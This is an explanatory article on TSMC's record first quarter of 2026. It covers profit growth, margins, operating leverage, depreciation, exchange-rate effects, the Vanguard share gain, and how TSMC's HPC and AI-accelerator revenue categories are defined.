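# TSMC's record first quarter of 2026: profit, AI chip demand and the raised outlook

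## What TSMC makes and what it reported in April 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes most of the advanced processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems, so investors treat its quarterly results as a gauge of AI spending. On 16 April 2026 it reported a net profit of NT$572.48 billion (New Taiwan dollars, about US$18 billion) for January to March, up 58.3% from a year earlier, on revenue of US$35.90 billion. It also raised its sales forecast for the year, although a war in the Middle East was threatening supplies of energy and industrial materials.

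### The foundry business

TSMC, founded in 1987 and based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It pioneered the "pure-play" foundry, which designs no chips of its own. TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it never competes with its customers because it sells no chips under its own name. Customers can therefore hand over their designs without helping a rival, and they avoid the cost of building factories.

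The industry calls a chip factory a "fab" and a chip designer without one "fabless". The Star's *TSMC Q1 profit jumps 58% to record, beats expectations* (2026) names two TSMC customers, Nvidia and Apple. Nvidia designs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Henry Fund (2025), an analysis from an investment fund at the University of Iowa, describes Nvidia as fabless. Apple designs the processors in its phones and computers.

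TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, but two customers supplied 36% of its revenue. TSMC lists them only as Customer A (19%) and Customer B (17%). A Taiwan News report, which user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum, identifies Customer A as Nvidia, based on chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that Nvidia had become TSMC's biggest customer. This inference is fairly safe because Customer A's purchases doubled in a year, from NT$352 billion to NT$727 billion, which fits a seller of AI processors far better than a seller of phones.

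TSMC held 69.9% of the foundry market in 2025 and Samsung was second with 7.2%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency. TSMC puts its own share at 40% because it uses a wider definition of the market, "Foundry 2.0", which adds packaging, testing and the output of companies that make their own chips, except memory chips.

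### Wafers and nodes

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many copies of a chip at once. Machines build the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) and their wiring layer by layer, and the finished wafer is then cut into separate chips. AI processors are very large, so fewer of them fit on a wafer than smaller chips.

The most advanced factories use wafers 12 inches across. TSMC still runs some lines on 8-inch and 6-inch wafers and converts their output into 12-inch equivalents, so an 8-inch wafer counts as a little under half a wafer, based on its area. By this measure, TSMC shipped 4.174 million wafers in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue divided by shipments comes to about US$8,600 a wafer, but this isn't an actual wafer price, because the average combines decades-old processes with the latest ones and the revenue includes packaging.

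A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC names its nodes in nanometres, or billionths of a metre (N7, N5, N3, N2), and the coming ones in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre (A16, A14). A smaller number means a newer generation with more densely packed transistors, but the number no longer gives the size of any part of the chip. Nodes also come in variants. For example, N4 is an improved N5 and belongs to the 5-nanometre family.

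C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in April that a chip on the A14 node should run 10% to 15% faster than one on N2 at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% more density (LSEG transcript, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). These figures are targets, as volume production of A14 is due in 2028.

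For AI processors, the saving in power matters at least as much as the speed. A large data centre runs thousands of them around the clock, and its power supply and cooling limit how many it can hold, since nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat. If each calculation takes a quarter less power, the same supply can support a third more calculations.

AI processors need an advanced node, but not always the newest one. According to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*, Nvidia makes its Blackwell series of AI processors on a 4-nanometre process. That process belongs to the N5 family, two generations behind N2, which entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025. AI demand has since spread to N3. When an analyst asked Wei what was driving demand for that node, he answered that it was "still the HPC AI applications"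 (HPC, high-performance computing, is TSMC's sales category for processors in data centres, PCs and networks).

### From a design to a data centre

TSMC earns its money by manufacturing chips that other companies design, such as Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Nvidia designs the circuit in software, using TSMC's technical files, which specify what its process can manufacture. Once the design is final, TSMC makes a set of masks, plates patterned with the image of each layer, and uses them to print the circuit onto wafers.

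The processor also needs very fast memory close beside it, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC's main packaging method for AI processors, CoWoS, mounts processor chips next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared connecting layer. Other manufacturers supply the memory.

Nvidia pays for the work up to this point. TSMC charges its customers for making wafers and for related services such as masks and packaging, and at the end of March they owed it the equivalent of 26 days of sales. Nvidia then sells the processors, often as part of larger systems, to server makers and cloud companies. The cloud companies install them in data centres and rent out the computing power or run their own AI services.

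Most of the money spent in this supply chain does not reach the foundry. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ended in late April 2026. That is more than twice TSMC's revenue from all its customers in a quarter covering mostly the same months.

TSMC is therefore one step removed from the spending that drives its AI orders. Wei described the cloud providers as mainly his "customers' customers" and said that both they and TSMC's direct customers were giving it a strong signal about demand. A company that runs data centres can place orders with TSMC itself when it designs a processor for its own use.

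### The quarter in figures

TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) compares the first quarter of 2026 with the previous quarter and with the same quarter of 2025. In the table, "sequential" refers to the first comparison and "year on year" to the second.

| | Q1 2026 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2025 | Sequential change | Year-on-year change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 1,134.10 | 1,046.09 | 839.25 | +8.4% | +35.1% |
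| Revenue (US$ billion) | 35.90 | 33.73 | 25.53 | +6.4% | +40.6% |
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 62.3% | 58.8% | +3.9 points | +7.4 points |
| Operating margin | 58.1% | 54.0% | 48.5% | +4.1 points | +9.6 points |
| Net profit margin | 50.5% | 48.3% | 43.1% | +2.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Net profit (NT$ billion) | 572.48 | 505.74 | 361.56 | +13.2% | +58.3% |
| Earnings per share (NT$) | 22.08 | 19.50 | 13.94 | +13.2% | +58.3% |

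Revenue is the value of everything TSMC sold in the quarter, before any costs. Making the chips cost NT$382.80 billion, which left a gross profit of NT$751.30 billion. Gross margin, which is gross profit as a share of revenue, was 66.2%. Press reports sometimes confuse the two. For example, *TSMC Q1 net profit hits record high* (Chang and Huang, 2026) describes gross margin as the difference between revenue and the cost of goods sold, which is gross profit.

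TSMC then subtracts the costs of running the company, which included NT$67.76 billion for research and development and NT$26.25 billion for sales and administration. After adding a small amount of other operating income, it had an operating profit of NT$658.97 billion. This gave it an operating margin, or operating profit as a share of revenue, of 58.1%.

Net profit is what remains for shareholders after all other income and expenses are counted. TSMC gained NT$28.83 billion from outside its operations, nearly all of it interest on its large cash holdings, and booked NT$115.00 billion in income tax. A very small amount went to the minority owners of its subsidiaries. The remaining NT$572.48 billion, the figure in the headlines, was about half of TSMC's sales.

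Earnings per share are the net profit divided by roughly 25.9 billion shares. Investors in New York hold the stock through depositary receipts, each representing five ordinary shares, so American reports list earnings of US$3.49 per receipt (TSMC, 2026).

Quarter-on-quarter and year-on-year comparisons can show opposite trends. Revenue from smartphone chips fell 11% from the previous quarter, but it was up roughly 25% from the first quarter of 2025, based on the revenue shares that TSMC publishes. Phone sales are seasonal, and a year-on-year comparison largely removes that effect.

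TSMC sells mostly in US dollars but keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars. The US dollar averaged NT$31.59 in the first quarter of 2026, down from NT$32.88 a year earlier, so revenue grew 40.6% in US dollars but 35.1% in New Taiwan dollars. The 58.3% rise in profit is in New Taiwan dollars, so it is comparable with the 35.1% figure. Profit grew faster than revenue because all three margins widened.

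In the first quarter, N3 brought in 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue, N5 36% and N7 13%. TSMC groups these three nodes as advanced technologies, which together made up 74%. Older processes, some with features above 0.1 micrometres, supplied the rest. These percentages exclude packaging and other services. The April table did not list N2, although the node was already in volume production. By the third quarter, N2 accounted for 8% of wafer revenue, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24.

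By region, North American customers supplied 76% of total revenue, the rest of the Asia-Pacific region 9%, China 7%, and Japan and the combined region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa 4% each. TSMC assigns revenue mainly by where a customer has its headquarters. A processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia counts as North American even if it ends up in a data centre in Europe, so the 76% reflects where the designers are and is no guide to where the chips go. (By type of product, high-performance computing made up 61% of revenue.)

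TSMC publishes guidance, its forecast for the next quarter, with its results. In April TSMC (2026) expected second-quarter revenue of US$39.0 billion to US$40.2 billion, a gross margin of 65.5% to 67.5% and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5%. The margin forecasts assume an exchange rate of NT$31.7 to the US dollar. The midpoint of the revenue range implied growth of 10% from the first quarter. TSMC's guidance can be too low. In January it forecast a first-quarter gross margin of at most 65.0%, and the actual margin was 1.2 percentage points higher.

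Most headlines called TSMC's first-quarter profit a record, and it was the company's highest quarterly profit up to then. It passed the NT$505.74 billion that TSMC (2026) had announced in January. The record stood until July, when TSMC (2026) reported NT$706.56 billion for the second quarter. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reported NT$763.06 billion for the third quarter. Financial News' *TSMC Reports Earnings, Sets New Record for Net Profit* (2026) counted July's result as the fifth record in a row, which makes April's the fourth in a run that began in the second quarter of 2025. When profit rises every quarter, every quarter sets a record, so the growth rate is more informative. TrendForce's *TSMC 1Q26 Net Income Soars 58% YoY to NT$572.5B Record* (2026) mentions a longer streak of nine quarters in which profit was higher than a year earlier,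 whether or not it set a record.

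## Why profit rose faster than revenue

TSMC's revenue grew 35.1% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, but the cost of making its chips grew only 10.7%, and net profit grew 58.3%. Much of the cost of a chip factory is its machines, which cost the same whether or not they are used, so once the factory is running, each extra wafer adds far more revenue than cost. This effect, called operating leverage, explains most of the gap between revenue growth and profit growth. TSMC also earned more per wafer than a year earlier, while a stronger New Taiwan dollar reduced its profit.

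### From revenue to net profit

TSMC reported these amounts in April, in billions of New Taiwan dollars. (The table leaves out two very small items, other operating income and the share of minority owners.)

| | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 839.25 | 1,134.10 | +294.85 | +35.1% |
| Cost of revenue | 345.85 | 382.80 | +36.95 | +10.7% |
| Gross profit | 493.40 | 751.30 | +257.90 | +52.3% |
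| Operating expenses | 85.19 | 94.01 | +8.82 | +10.4% |
| Operating profit | 407.08 | 658.97 | +251.89 | +61.9% |
| Non-operating gain | 23.82 | 28.83 | +5.01 | +21.0% |
| Income tax | 70.17 | 115.00 | +44.83 | +63.9% |
| Net profit | 361.56 | 572.48 | +210.92 | +58.3% |

Cost of revenue covers materials, factory wages, electricity and depreciation of the machines. It rose by NT$37 billion while revenue rose by NT$295 billion, so about 87% of the added revenue became gross profit. That is well above the 66.2% gross margin on all sales, because TSMC would have had to pay many of its costs without the extra orders too.

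Operating expenses also grew more slowly than sales. Research and development spending rose by a fifth, but sales and administration costs fell by 8%, and together they fell from 10.2% of revenue to 8.3%. TSMC's management uses the term "operating leverage" mainly for this effect in operating expenses. Factory costs also lag behind sales, and the sums there are much larger.

Operating profit therefore grew 61.9%. Net profit grew slightly less because tax rose a little faster than profit, and because interest on TSMC's cash did not keep pace with operating profit.

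TSMC's net profit was NT$211 billion higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The added revenue would have brought in about NT$127 billion of that if TSMC had kept 43.1% of it as net profit, as it did in the first quarter of 2025. The other NT$84 billion, or 40% of the increase, came from wider margins.

This split depends on the order of the calculation. The wider margin added NT$84 billion when applied to the new, larger revenue, but would have added only NT$62 billion on the old revenue. The NT$22 billion difference arose because sales and margins grew together. Sales growth accounts for more of the profit increase either way, but without wider margins profit would have risen by only 35%.

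### Depreciation and utilisation

TSMC pays for machines when it buys them but deducts their cost from profit over several years, as depreciation. According to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026), depreciation fell to NT$163.3 billion from NT$173.0 billion a year earlier. Over the same year, the book value of TSMC's property, plant and equipment rose 16%, to NT$3.95 trillion.

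A growing company's depreciation can fall because of timing. Equipment that TSMC has bought but not yet put to use adds to book value but not to depreciation. Fully depreciated machines can also keep producing wafers without adding to it. Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, said on TSMC's April call that some N3 equipment, in use since late 2022, would be fully depreciated by 2027. That implies TSMC depreciates this equipment over about five years. Much of the early equipment for N5, which went into production in 2020, was therefore probably fully depreciated by the first quarter of 2026.

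Depreciation per wafer shipped fell from about NT$53,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to about NT$39,000 a year later. Cost of revenue per wafer fell by almost the same amount, from about NT$106,000 to NT$92,000. The comparison is only approximate, because some of the depreciation belongs to research equipment, and TSMC charges part of the cost of a wafer only when it sells it, which may be in a later quarter. Still, it seems that TSMC's other production costs grew roughly in line with output, and that nearly all the saving per wafer came from spreading slightly lower depreciation over 28% more wafers.

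Depreciation fell from 20.6% of revenue to 14.4%. This drop of 6.2 percentage points equals nearly two-thirds of the 9.6-point rise in the operating margin.

The decline in depreciation did not last. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports depreciation of NT$359.5 billion for the half-year, which leaves NT$196.2 billion for the second quarter. That was 20% more than in the first quarter and 5% more than a year earlier. Depreciation will almost certainly rise further, since TSMC spent more than twice as much on new plant and equipment in those six months as it charged in depreciation.

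Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, determines how many wafers these fixed costs are spread across. TSMC attributed the rise in its gross margin, from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 66.2%, to higher utilisation, "cost improvement efforts" and the exchange rate. In LSEG's transcript of the April call, Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, also credited utilisation and cost savings with lifting the margin above TSMC's January forecast.

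The cost improvements overlap with utilisation, because much of the effort goes into getting more wafers out of existing factories. For example, TSMC shifts some work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines, using idle machines on one node to ease a shortage on another. The additional wafers need materials and power but hardly any new equipment.

### Volume, price and product mix

Operating leverage explains why more wafers bring in more profit, but TSMC also received more revenue for each one. It shipped 28.1% more wafers than a year earlier, and its revenue per wafer rose 9.8% in US dollars, from about US$7,800 to US$8,600. Together, these changes account for the 40.6% rise in dollar revenue. The 915,000 additional wafers would have brought in US$7.2 billion of the US$10.4 billion increase at the old revenue per wafer, and the higher revenue per wafer added the other US$3.2 billion.

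Revenue per wafer can rise even if prices don't change. In a hypothetical example, a foundry that sells half its wafers at US$14,000 and half at US$2,000 averages US$8,000 per wafer. If the expensive wafers grow to 55% of shipments, the average rises to US$8,600 at the same prices. TSMC's product mix moved modestly in this direction, as N3 rose from 22% to 25% of wafer revenue and N7 fell from 15% to 13%. Growth in packaging revenue can also raise revenue per wafer.

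TSMC does not publish its prices, so outsiders can only estimate how much it raised them in 2026. The 9.8% is probably an upper limit on the average dollar price increase for the same product, because a shift toward more expensive chips and the growth of packaging account for part of it. Prices on particular nodes may have risen by more.

Wei has described TSMC's pricing policy only in general terms. When an analyst asked him in April whether TSMC's profitability reflected its real value, Wei took the question to be about pricing and answered that TSMC regards its customers as partners and does not change its prices "dramatically". In July, some makers of memory chips had gross margins as high as 86%. According to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he was jealous, but that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase.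 He joked that he would be happy with 68%, almost exactly the margin TSMC had just reported.

His remarks rule out a sudden jump in prices but not regular, smaller increases. 虎嗅网's *日赚17亿，台积电还担心钱不够花* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, mentions a market rumour that TSMC will raise prices on advanced nodes by another 5% to 10% in 2027. Dolphin Research, an investor commentary, puts the premium on some rush orders in the second quarter at more than 50%. Such orders can hardly have been common in the first quarter, because a 50% premium on one in ten average-priced wafers would alone have raised revenue per wafer by 5%, about half of the entire increase.

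Even a modest price rise raises profit substantially, because it adds revenue but almost no cost. If TSMC had charged 5% more for everything it sold in the first quarter of 2025, its gross margin would have been 60.8% instead of 58.8%.

Lower production costs raised gross margin more than higher-priced chips did. In New Taiwan dollars, revenue per wafer rose 5.5%, while cost per wafer fell 13.6%. The fall in cost accounts for roughly 5.5 percentage points of the 7.4-point rise in gross margin, and higher revenue per wafer accounts for the other 2 or so.

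### The exchange rate

Revenue per wafer rose less in New Taiwan dollars than in US dollars because the New Taiwan dollar had strengthened over the year. At the exchange rate of early 2025, the quarter's revenue of US$35.90 billion would have been worth about NT$1,180 billion, or NT$46 billion more than TSMC recorded.

A stronger New Taiwan dollar also narrows the margin, since revenue shrinks while wages, electricity and factory depreciation in Taiwan stay the same. If all of TSMC's costs were in New Taiwan dollars, its gross margin would have been 67.6% at the exchange rate of the first quarter of 2025, 1.3 points above the actual figure. The currency's real effect was smaller, because TSMC also has costs in foreign currencies, and these became cheaper.

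When TSMC said a "more favorable" exchange rate had helped its margin, it was comparing the quarter with the last quarter of 2025, when the US dollar averaged NT$31.01. By the same method, the dollar's rise to NT$31.59 in the first quarter accounts for at most 0.6 points of the 3.9-point rise in gross margin.

Profit growth was even higher in US dollars than in the headlines. Earnings per depositary receipt rose 65%, from US$2.12 to US$3.49.

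By the third quarter, annual growth was higher in New Taiwan dollars than in US dollars, the reverse of the first quarter. Revenue rose 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Profit rose 68.7% in New Taiwan dollars, or about 58% in US dollars. Between the first and third quarters, profit growth therefore increased from 58% to 69% in New Taiwan dollars but fell from 65% to 58% in US dollars. The US dollar figures are the better guide to demand because TSMC's customers pay mostly in that currency.

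### What management expected to move the margin

In April, Huang told analysts which factors he expected to raise or lower gross margin in the second half of 2026. The largest new drag was N2. When a node starts production, TSMC begins to charge depreciation on new machines that produce few wafers at first, and the yield (the share of chips that work) is still improving. The new node therefore starts with a low margin and lowers the company's average, which TSMC calls dilution. Huang expected N2 to reduce gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points for the whole of 2026.

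In July he put the effect at 3 to 4 points for the second half. This was no worse than the April forecast, because TSMC had expected hardly any effect in the first half, so the average over the year is about 2 points.

N2's margin should improve as its output grows, but TSMC expects its new factories outside Taiwan to reduce its gross margin by a growing amount over the next several years. Huang forecast a reduction of 2 to 3 percentage points in the early stages of the expansion and 3 to 4 points later on. Wei said in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and expected to improve the cost structure there, but he gave no target.

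Huang also warned that the war in the Middle East was likely to raise the prices of some chemicals and gases. He said it was too early to estimate the effect, and he did not mention it when he discussed the same subject in July.

Huang expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average in the second half of 2026 and then exceed it. N3 had been in volume production since late 2022, so reaching the average would take nearly four years. N3 already supplied a quarter of wafer revenue, so its margin has a considerable effect on the average. Asked what would happen once N3's equipment was fully depreciated, Huang gave no figure but said that margins on earlier nodes had generally been "very high" at that stage. If N2 develops in the same way, its margin will stay below the average for several years, though the gap will shrink.

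TSMC's long-term gross margin target is much lower than its recent results. The target is 56% or higher "through the cycle", or across good and bad years, and TSMC had raised it from 53% only in January. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked whether such strong demand had changed management's thinking. Huang replied only that TSMC continuously reviews its long-term plans and would announce any change.

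The first-quarter margin was 10 points above this 56% minimum. If the margin had been 56% and everything else unchanged, net profit would have been about NT$476 billion, up 32% from a year earlier, and would have grown more slowly than revenue. The target is a floor rather than a forecast, but the gap suggests how much of the quarter's profit depended on favourable conditions that management was not willing to promise.

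### The second quarter and the Vanguard shares

Results from the next two quarters will give a first indication of whether the margin holds. The table shows year-on-year growth rates, and non-operating gains in billions of New Taiwan dollars.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth in NT$ | 35.1% | 36.0% | 50.9% |
| Revenue growth in US$ | 40.6% | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| Net profit growth in NT$ | 58.3% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
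| Gross margin | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| Operating margin | 58.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Non-operating gain | 28.83 | 95.83 | 34.59 |
| Net profit margin | 50.5% | 55.6% | 51.1% |

In the second quarter, profit grew more than twice as fast as revenue. Operating leverage was again part of the reason, with a gross margin of 67.7%, slightly above the top of TSMC's forecast range. But the non-operating gain was more than three times the previous quarter's, and NT$63.2 billion of it came from shares in Vanguard International Semiconductor.

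Vanguard is a smaller Taiwanese foundry that uses older processes. Washinmura's *TSMC Disposes of 152 Million VIS Shares, Recording NT$63.2 Billion Gain* (2026) reproduces TSMC's announcement of the sale. TSMC sold 152 million shares at NT$160.60 each, for a total of NT$24.4 billion. It kept 354.7 million shares, or 19.0% of Vanguard.

An accounting rule made the gain far larger than the sale itself. TSMC had owned about 27% of Vanguard and treated it as an affiliate, so it carried the shares in its books at their original cost plus its portion of Vanguard's later profits, regardless of their market price. After the sale, Vanguard no longer counted as an affiliate, and TSMC had to revalue its remaining shares at the market price. If that was close to the sale price, around NT$19 billion of the gain came from the shares TSMC sold and NT$44 billion from those it kept. This gain can't recur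 in the same form, because TSMC now records changes in the value of its remaining stake outside net profit.

Huang told analysts in July that the gain had contributed NT$2.24 to earnings per share of NT$27.25. Without it, net profit would have been about NT$648 billion, up 63% year on year instead of 77%, and up 13% from the first quarter instead of 23%. Operating profit, which excludes such gains, rose 65% year on year. Profit from making chips therefore grew much faster than revenue, but by less than the 77.4% increase in net profit that TSMC announced in July.

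The gain also distorted the next comparison. The net profit margin fell from 55.6% to 51.1% in the third quarter, which looks like a sharp decline. In 蘇 (2026), in *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因*, the analyst 紀緯明 explains that the Vanguard gain had inflated the earlier figure, and that operating profit still rose 14.3% from the second quarter. (A report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn by 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, attributes the gain to shares in Winbond, a memory maker. This is a mistake, as TSMC's own account names Vanguard.)

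### The third quarter and the cost of N2

In the third quarter, gross margin fell 1.3 points from the second quarter to 66.4%, as N2 grew from 3% of wafer revenue to 8%. The margin was within the 65% to 67% range Huang had forecast in July. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明* (2026) reports that TSMC blamed the early costs of N2 and of its overseas factories, partly offset by savings elsewhere.

Three months earlier, TSMC had predicted the size and cause of the fall in its margin, which supports the view that start-up costs were responsible and not weak demand. This is better evidence than 虎嗅网 offers. 虎嗅网 argues that start-up costs must be the cause because profit rose while the margin fell, but profit can also rise when a company cuts its prices to sell more.

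TSMC does not publish margins for single nodes, but its figures allow a rough estimate for N2. If N2 lowered the gross margin by 3 to 4 points, as Huang had forecast, the rest of the company had a gross margin of about 70%. N2 made up 8% of revenue, so its own margin must have been 40 to 50 points lower, or roughly 20% to 30%. This suggests that the older nodes were more profitable than ever and that N2's margin still had much room to rise. It fits a Morgan Stanley forecast, cited by 虎嗅网, that gross margin will be close to 70% in 2027 if prices rise further.

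Operating leverage weakened during the year. In the second quarter, TSMC kept about 80% of the revenue it had added since the first quarter as gross profit. In the third quarter, it kept about 59% of the revenue it had added since the second. Operating profit rose 14.3% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose 17.6%. Year-on-year profit growth was still very high because the comparison was with a quarter in 2025 when the gross margin was 59.5%. As the higher margins of 2026 become the basis for comparison, profit growth should move closer to revenue growth unless margins widen again.

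TSMC did not expect its margins to widen by the end of the year. It forecast a gross margin of 65% to 67% and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5% for the fourth quarter (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

A gross margin of about 66% therefore looks sustainable while TSMC's factories are full, even with the costs of a new node. But orders didn't fall in any of these quarters, and if they did, operating profit would fall faster than revenue. If TSMC had sold a fifth fewer wafers in the first quarter of 2026 at the same prices, its operating profit would have been about 28% lower, assuming that depreciation and operating expenses stayed the same and all other production costs fell in line with volume. The real drop would probably be larger, because a factory can't cut its wage and electricity costs by a fifth as soon as orders fall.

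## What the 61% share for high-performance computing measures

High-performance computing (HPC) brought in 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. HPC includes AI chips, but also PC processors, ordinary server processors and network chips, so AI's share was almost certainly smaller than 61%. TSMC separately counts AI accelerators, the chips that do the main AI calculations, which made up less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025. AI's share lies somewhere between the two figures, but TSMC does not publish enough data to calculate it.

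### The HPC category and AI accelerators

TSMC groups its revenue by how the chips are used and calls each group a platform. In the first quarter, high-performance computing (HPC) made up 61% of revenue, smartphones 26%, the internet of things (small connected devices) 6%, cars 4%, digital consumer electronics 1% and everything else 2%.

HPC does not have to involve AI. According to *Business Activities*, a chapter of TSMC's annual report for 2025, the company introduced N4X, its first process designed specifically for HPC, in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. N4X was meant to reach the highest clock speeds in the 5-nanometre family.

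Unlike the percentages for each node, the platform percentages include packaging and masks. AI processors need a lot of advanced packaging, so HPC's share can rise when TSMC sells more packaging, even if it sells no more HPC wafers.

TSMC's definition of AI accelerators is much narrower. It covers graphics processors, custom AI chips and controllers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in data centres for AI training (creating a model) or inference (running the finished model). Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, repeated this definition on the April call.

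The definition leaves out CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system and most of its programs. Every AI server has them, so Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, asked in April whether TSMC would start to include them. Wei replied that TSMC can't tell whether a CPU is for an AI server or a conventional one, according to LSEG. He added that the company might consider including them "someday later".

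His reason is plausible for most server CPUs. TSMC delivers them to the company that designed them, which may sell the same model to a bank for its database and to a cloud company for its AI servers. His reason is less convincing for CPUs that a designer sells as part of a complete AI system, as Nvidia does. TSMC could probably identify many of those, but a count that included only some AI CPUs would be hard to interpret.

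### The last published accelerator share

On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, Wei said that accelerators had brought in a "high-teens" percentage of total revenue in 2025. TSMC did not update that share in April or July, so there is no accelerator figure for the same period as the 61%.

TSMC's revenue in 2025 was US$122 billion. HPC made up 58% of that, or about US$71 billion. If "high-teens" means 17% to 19%, accelerators brought in US$21 billion to US$23 billion, only about three-tenths of HPC revenue. The other US$49 billion or so came from CPUs, network chips, PC graphics processors and other products.

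Some of that US$49 billion also depended on AI. Customer A, which is probably Nvidia, supplied 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, at least as much as the high-teens percentage that came from all companies' AI accelerators. Because that percentage includes other companies' accelerators, a considerable part of Nvidia's purchases must have been other chips. Some of these would be CPUs and network chips for AI data centres, and some would be graphics processors for gaming PCs, which have little to do with AI.

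The node figures don't isolate AI either. N3, for example, serves phones, cars and connected devices as well as AI processors.

### The growth forecast to 2029

In January, TSMC raised its forecast for accelerator revenue, saying it expected compound annual growth to approach a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage from 2024 to 2029. At a steady 55% a year, revenue would multiply about ninefold over those five years, and at 58% it would multiply nearly tenfold.

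TSMC expected its total revenue to grow by close to 25% a year over the same period, which would roughly triple it. Accelerators' share of revenue would therefore also roughly triple from its 2024 level.

The forecast is a five-year average and doesn't give a figure for each year. Growth of 80% in one year and 35% in the next would fit it about as well as two years at 56%. One of the five years had already ended when TSMC announced the new rate.

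Wei made the forecast slightly more optimistic in April, when he told Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs that growth was heading "toward higher 50s". When Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for an update in July, Wei would not give a number because, he said, it kept increasing, but he called growth "stronger than what we said before" (LSEG's transcript). The exact rate matters because small differences compound over five years. At 65% a year, for instance, accelerator revenue would grow twelvefold instead of nine- or tenfold.

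### Hard cases

The boundaries are easier to see with individual chips. The table applies TSMC's two categories to six of them.

| Chip | HPC? | AI accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell processor | Yes | Yes |
| Base layer of a stack of AI memory | Yes | Yes |
| CPU in an AI server | Yes | No |
| Network chip in an AI data centre | Yes | No |
| PC processor | Yes | No |
| Phone chip that runs AI | No | No |

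PC chips are the part of HPC that has least to do with AI. TSMC counts a PC processor as HPC whatever the PC is used for. It also counts the graphics processor in a gaming PC as HPC, although it would count a similar chip in a data centre as an accelerator.

Network chips pass data between the thousands of processors that must work together on the same task in an AI data centre. They are as necessary as the accelerators, but TSMC's definition excludes them. 张 reports that in October Wei named network chips and CPUs as two sources of demand in addition to accelerators.

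TSMC's new COUPE technology makes this boundary less clear. It combines an optical chip and its electronic controller in a single unit that sends data as light, and Wei said in July that production had started. The unit can share a package with an HPC processor, and if that processor is an accelerator, the definition leaves unclear whether the optical part counts as well.

The accelerator figure excludes CPUs, and this gap is growing because of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps instead of only answering questions. An agent may search files, run programs and check the results, and much of this work runs on CPUs. Wei said in July that agentic AI was making CPUs important again in AI data centres and that nearly all the companies designing these CPUs were TSMC customers. When Laura Chen of Citigroup asked him to compare the growth of CPUs and accelerators, he gave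 no numbers but said TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of the different types of chip. If agents need more CPUs for each accelerator, the accelerator figure will miss a growing part of AI demand.

TSMC counts only data-centre chips as AI accelerators, so it puts a phone chip that runs an AI model in the smartphone category. If people ran more of their AI on phones, TSMC's accelerator revenue could fall while the use of AI grew.

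High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips on top of a base die, which controls the stack and connects it to the processor. The base die is a logic chip, like a processor, so a foundry can make it. Wei listed base dies among the HPC and AI products that use N3, and TSMC's definition of accelerators includes memory controllers. Other manufacturers make the memory chips above the base die, and those chips don't appear in TSMC's revenue.

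AI also creates demand for chips other than accelerators. In July, Wei said that power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. TSMC makes these chips on processes such as 0.18 micrometres, which are far older than the nodes it calls advanced. It adapted one such process for the 48-volt power systems of both AI servers and electric cars.

### Why dollar amounts are better evidence

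HPC's share rose 6 percentage points from the last quarter of 2025 to reach 61%. It had also risen 6 points a year earlier, from 53% to 59%, according to TSMC's figures. Phone makers launch many of their main models in the autumn, so orders for phone chips are high late in the year and fall in the first quarter. HPC's share then rises even if its own revenue doesn't, so the latest increase doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden jump in demand for HPC.

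In the first quarter of 2026, high-performance computing (HPC) revenue grew 20% from the previous quarter in New Taiwan dollars, while smartphone revenue fell 11%. If smartphone revenue had stayed the same, HPC's share would have been about 59% instead of 61%. The fall in smartphone revenue accounts for about 2 points of the 6-point rise in HPC's share.

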